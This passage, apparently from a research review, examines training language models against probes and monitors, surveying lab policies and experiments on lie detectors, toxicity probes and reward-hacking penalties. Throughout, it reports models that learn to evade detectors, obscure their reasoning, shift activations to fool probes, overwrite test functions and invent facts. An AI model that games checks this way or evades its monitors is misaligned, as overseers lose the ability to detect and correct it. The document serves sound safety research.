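The danger also depends on how strongly developers optimise against the tool. A score that enters the training loss influences every update. Developers could instead leave the score out of training and adjust their data or methods until it improves. They could also respond to an alarm by finding and fixing the cause of the bad behaviour. The mildest option is to use the tool only to choose among finished models, or to decide that none is fit for release. All of these uses favour models that the tool passes, but some give models much less opportunity to learn to evade it.

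Choosing the best of 32 finished models conveys at most five bits of information, because 32 is two to the fifth power, while a training run can optimize against the tool over thousands of updates. Selection also leaves each model's internals unchanged, so it can pick a model that already happens to be hard to read but can't make one harder to read.

Repeated selection can still fool a developer. Suppose a training recipe produces only deceptive models, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing the tool's check. If the developer keeps making new models until one passes, the chance of a pass is 65% within ten attempts and 88% within twenty. The tool would be as accurate as before, but a pass would be no evidence that the model is honest. Developers would also have to count the failures and treat a long run of them as evidence against the recipe.

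Timing matters for similar reasons. If developers alternate between penalizing what a tool detects and training for new abilities, bad behaviour can return after each penalty, and the versions that last will be the ones the tool misses. A single round at the end leaves less time for this to happen. Developers could also keep the earlier version of the model and run their safety tests on it. But even a single round removes the visible problems first, so a clean result afterwards is weaker evidence than it looks.

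Some of the disagreement about this research is about who will use the results. Defenders have argued that frontier companies are unlikely to adopt the methods soon, because changing their training systems would be difficult. Critics reply that a competent engineer could set up a probe to run on finished answers and add its score to the reward in a few days. If critics are right, the technical work won't delay companies for long.

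### What developers do now

Developers' published rules mostly concern the chain of thought. OpenAI's reinforcement learning guidelines of 29 September 2026 said that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The aim is to stop models from learning to evade those who monitor that reasoning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company also evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Monitorability is how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a softer rule that, all else equal, developers should prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

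Companies have had trouble keeping reasoning out of the training signal. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to that signal. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded reasoning in some of its training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

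Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that training on outputs alone, which Mowshowitz's rule would permit, can spoil the reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well. Also, because the answer depends on the text before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces that reasoning.

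OpenAI's public accounts describe using activations for monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers check the model's activations at every piece of text it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes these classifiers as the first layer, followed by models that review reasoning and tool use, and then by agents that can read the full transcript. Human responders can step in when the system finds a serious problem.

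Neither account describes the probe scores as part of the reward, so this is much closer to the survey's suggestion of monitoring training than to its suggestion about reward functions. The probes can still affect what the model learns, though much less directly than a penalty on its activations would. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers should also adjust graders to penalize attempts to exploit the test environment, so a developer might change a grader after a probe reveals such an attempt.

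## What experiments have found

Researchers have tested probe-based training on small open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They chose behaviours that people or other models can label, such as lying about a document or cheating on a coding test. None of the probes measures a model's goals, so the results apply to the survey's proposal only by analogy.

### Lie detectors that help label the data

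Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts information in the prompt. They used 5% of the data to train a lie detector, a probe on the middle layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then used the detector to simulate raters' preferences for the rest. A truthful answer scored 1, a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie 2. With these scores, the simulated raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. The simulation represents raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless the detector flags it.

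How often the trained models lied depended heavily on the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it catches. One set of models learned through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, these models lied in response to most questions, with rates rising above 85%. In one comparison, a model lied 8% of the time after training with a detector that caught 95% of lies, and 93% of the time after training with one that caught 57%.

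Those rates are higher than a simple calculation would suggest. If a detector missed 30% of lies at random, the average reward for a lie would be 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.7 = −0.1, compared with 1 for telling the truth. Lying would have the higher average reward only if the detector caught fewer than a third of lies. But a real detector's misses follow a pattern, and a model that tries many answers can learn it.

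Cundy and Gleave also tried DPO, a form of preference training that uses fixed pairs of answers rather than answers the model generates during training. At realistic detection rates, models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time. This is a little less reassuring than it sounds, because their rate of lying roughly matched how often the labels favoured lies, which suggests that DPO was too weak an optimizer to exploit the detector's gaps.

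The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. With GRPO and a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. The penalty made much less difference when the detector caught 91% of lies, and no significant difference with DPO. It worked partly because it kept the trained model close to one that was already fairly honest. A KL penalty towards a model with a hidden bad goal would help preserve that goal.

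The study used a single dataset and didn't measure how helpful the answers were, and the detector's training examples closely matched the test questions. The detector read the original model's activations throughout, so the study doesn't show what happens when a trained model's own activations determine its score.

### Toxicity after two kinds of training

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without alignment training, to reply less offensively to toxic online comments. The model wrote five replies to each comment. A probe picked the least and most toxic replies, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with an ordinary classifier that read only the text in place of the probe.

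Detection was measured after training with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Held-out" probes were fitted before training but not used in it, and "new" probes were fitted after it.

| Source of the preference labels | Toxic replies | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

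Before training, the model gave toxic replies 23% of the time. Training with the text classifier reduced toxicity slightly more than training with the probes did, but it left toxicity harder to detect, even though it never involved the model's internals. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to rank replies by a probe's score favors keeping the features that the probe reads. The probes also scored replies from the starting model before DPO began, so the model could not have improved those scores by shifting its activations during training.

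They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given text. The text was toxic, and the loss included a penalty from frozen probes on the model's live activations. Toxicity rose to 38% without the penalty and 35% with it. New probes reached an AUROC of 0.958 without the penalty and between 0.957 and 0.973 with it, so the penalty did not clearly improve detection. The probes used in training lost a little accuracy.

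These differences are small. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with one random seed and measured toxicity on 100 comments, so the gap between 38% and 35% is three replies.

### Refitting the probe as the model changes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, compares frozen probes with probes that keep up with the model. The training loss is

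L = L_probe + β · L_KL

L_probe = (1/T) · Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ))

T is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the answers, hₜ is the activations at token t, and zₖ is the score from probe k, which is positive when the probe detects harmful or dishonest text. If a single probe gives an answer's three tokens scores of 0.5, −0.4 and −2, they contribute 1.5, 0.6 and 0, for an average loss of 0.7. Once every score is −1 or lower, the probe loss is zero and no longer changes the model.

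This loss has no task reward, unlike the general reward formula, and gradients pass straight through the probe into the model. The KL term applies only to ordinary, harmless instructions. It protects the model's general abilities without constraining its answers to harmful requests.

The researchers ran the harmfulness tests on Mistral 7B Instruct, which has little safety training, and on a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. They used either a single linear probe or a set of 16 non-linear probes that all had to classify the text as harmless. When they updated the probes during training, they refitted them after every step on the same labelled texts, using the current model's activations.

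When models were trained against frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. The table gives average scores on 40 direct harmful requests from a separate test set, from 0 (no harmful help) to 1 (the most harmful help).

| Model | Before | One probe, frozen | One probe, updated | 16 probes, frozen | 16 probes, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
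| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

The updated probes did much better, but the low scores overstate how well the models behaved. The models explicitly refused at most 1% of requests. Some answers changed the subject to something harmless, such as treating a question about bombs as one about cooking. Others appeared to comply but contained nothing usable. A large share, particularly from Mistral, were repetitive, broken or nearly empty. The loss penalizes harmful activations without specifying a good answer, so gibberish can satisfy it.

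The improvement was also easy to undo. When the Llama model trained against 16 updated probes was fine-tuned on 400 harmless conversations, its harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning raised the score of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had its usual safety training, only from 0.11 to 0.12.

To improve honesty, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, with continuously updated probes. The MASK test compares a model's answer to a plain question with what it says under pressure to mislead, and scores how often the two don't conflict. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. The answers stayed coherent, and the model kept its general abilities. These scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best training step using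 the same 100 MASK prompts that produced the reported scores. They give no honesty result for frozen probes, so the comparison between frozen and updated probes relies on the harmfulness results.

New linear probes could still detect both dishonesty and harmfulness. After training with updated probes, the new probes' AUROC was 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99 before training, and 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88–0.89. AUROC for harmfulness was about as high after training against frozen probes, so training had made those particular probes ineffective without making harmfulness undetectable. When the researchers instead fitted new probes after every training step, harmfulness became harder to detect in some later layers.

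The appendix extends the detection test to other data. Harmfulness remained easy to detect on all four datasets, and dishonesty on three. On MASK, fresh probes reached an AUROC of only 0.73 before training, and 0.72 or 0.69 afterwards. At an AUROC of about 0.7, a probe ranks an honest answer as more suspicious than a dishonest one roughly three times in ten. Training made detection only slightly worse on MASK, but the probe was already a poor lie detector on this test, which is the one that shows the honesty gain.

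The 0.98–0.99 figure also comes from labelled texts in a dataset. It shows that the trained model still represents familiar lies differently from familiar truths, which is good evidence against the strongest version of Mowshowitz's rule. But it doesn't establish that a probe would detect a new lie the model came up with itself.

### Training when cheating pays

In the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, nothing rewarded the harmful answers. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied the harder case of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a loophole instead of doing the task properly. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on three tasks, with ten random seeds per condition. In a coding task, the model could overwrite the function that ran its tests. In a medical task, it got half credit for agreeing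 with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In a biography task, the reward weighted detail so heavily that the model learned to invent facts.

Most of the analysis concerns coding. Wong and colleagues fitted their main probe on general examples of deception and kept it frozen while it read the model's live activations during training. Before training, the probe caught only 51% of hacks in a test set, so one would expect it to work poorly, given Cundy and Gleave's results. The model learned to hack in most runs, even when the penalty was as large as the reward for a correct solution. A probe fitted on hacks from the same task caught 92% of them and was highly effective at suppressing hacking.

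Wong and colleagues measured representation drift by scoring the same text with the starting model's activations and then with the trained model's. Under the standard penalty from the main probe, the score fell by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they increased the monitor's share of the reward, hacking fell (a correlation of −0.65) and drift tended to increase, though the relationship with drift was much weaker (a correlation of −0.24 with the change in score). At twice the standard weight, with a penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

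Screening with probes, which drops flagged answers instead of penalizing them, removed the drift but didn't end the hacking. Dropping an answer gives the model no reason to avoid it, and hacks that the probe misses are still rewarded. Even screening with the true labels left hacking in four of ten runs. Those labels covered only successful hacks without a correct solution, so answers that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the training data and reinforced the hacking.

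Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by flipping the true labels at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or beat the main probe and a language-model judge, which had scored 76% and 86% before training. The reward for cheating was 3.5, including 0.5 for code that compiles. A 90% accurate monitor with a penalty of 3 reduces that to 0.8 on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and earns about 1.25 after false alarms, more than cheating does. With a 70% accurate monitor, cheating earns 1.4 and honesty 0.65, yet the real monitors still did no better than this one. Accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well a monitor will work if the model can learn its errors.

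Models also cheated less when problems were easier to solve honestly. Without a monitor, every run on the hardest coding problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set. This fits Goodfire's advice to give the model another good way to succeed during training.

The lessons applied unevenly to the other tasks. A more sensitive probe, easier questions and screening reduced sycophancy in the medical task by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. The same changes reduced hacking in the biography task by only 9 points, while a better judge that read only the text reduced it by 86 points.

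### Whether an ordinary penalty causes drift

Wong and colleagues say their drift result contradicts *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), a study of deception probes by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues. According to Wong and colleagues, the earlier study found that models change their activations to evade a probe when its score is part of the loss, but that an ordinary reward penalty isn't enough to cause this. That finding fits the view that reinforcement learning does less damage than sending gradients through a probe.

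Wong and colleagues have decent evidence that the penalty contributes to the drift. Under screening, models hacked without drifting, so learning to hack doesn't produce drift by itself. The drift was also largest at the layer the probe read, smaller at a nearby layer and absent from an early one. But it appeared only after hacking had become common, so it can't explain how the hacking began. Drift also isn't always a sign of concealment. In one run, the model never learned to hack, but an oversensitive probe at first wrongly flagged about 60% of its answers, and the drift mostly removed these false alarms.

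Several differences in design could explain the disagreement. Wong and colleagues' model discovered the loopholes without encouragement, whereas they list Taufeeque and colleagues among earlier researchers who used prompts, fine-tuning or length penalties to make hacking more likely. They also say that many earlier studies ran their probes on a frozen copy of the model, where drift can't reduce a penalty. Their KL coefficient of 0.001 left the model much freer to change than Cundy and Gleave's default of 0.1. These explanations are guesses until someone tests each factor separately.

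### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in whose activations the probe read and in whether training also rewarded the unwanted behaviour.

| Study | Activations | Use of the probe | Reward for the unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave | Original model's | Preference labels | Yes, for undetected lies |
| Wehner and Fritz, DPO | Original model's | Preference labels | No |
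| Wehner and Fritz, supervised | Live | Loss, frozen probes | Yes, through toxic training text |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | Live | Loss, frozen or updated probes | No |
| Wong and colleagues | Live | Penalty or screening, frozen probe | Yes, through loopholes |

Running the probe on the original model's activations, as *Features as Rewards* also did, deals with drift, but the probe can still miss some lies. Another way to handle drift is to update the probe as the model trains. The researchers who did this gave the model no reward for misbehaving, so it had little to lose by changing its behavior. Wong and colleagues gave their model a strong reason to misbehave but never updated the probe.

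The updated-probe runs were also much shorter, lasting 30 to 50 steps and using at most 800 prompts. Wong and colleagues' coding runs lasted 400 steps, with 256 answers per step, or about 102,000 in total. The counts aren't directly comparable, because only the shorter runs sent gradients through the probe, but those runs gave the models much less opportunity to find a way around it. The missing experiment is a long run with a continuously updated probe and a task reward that favours cheating.
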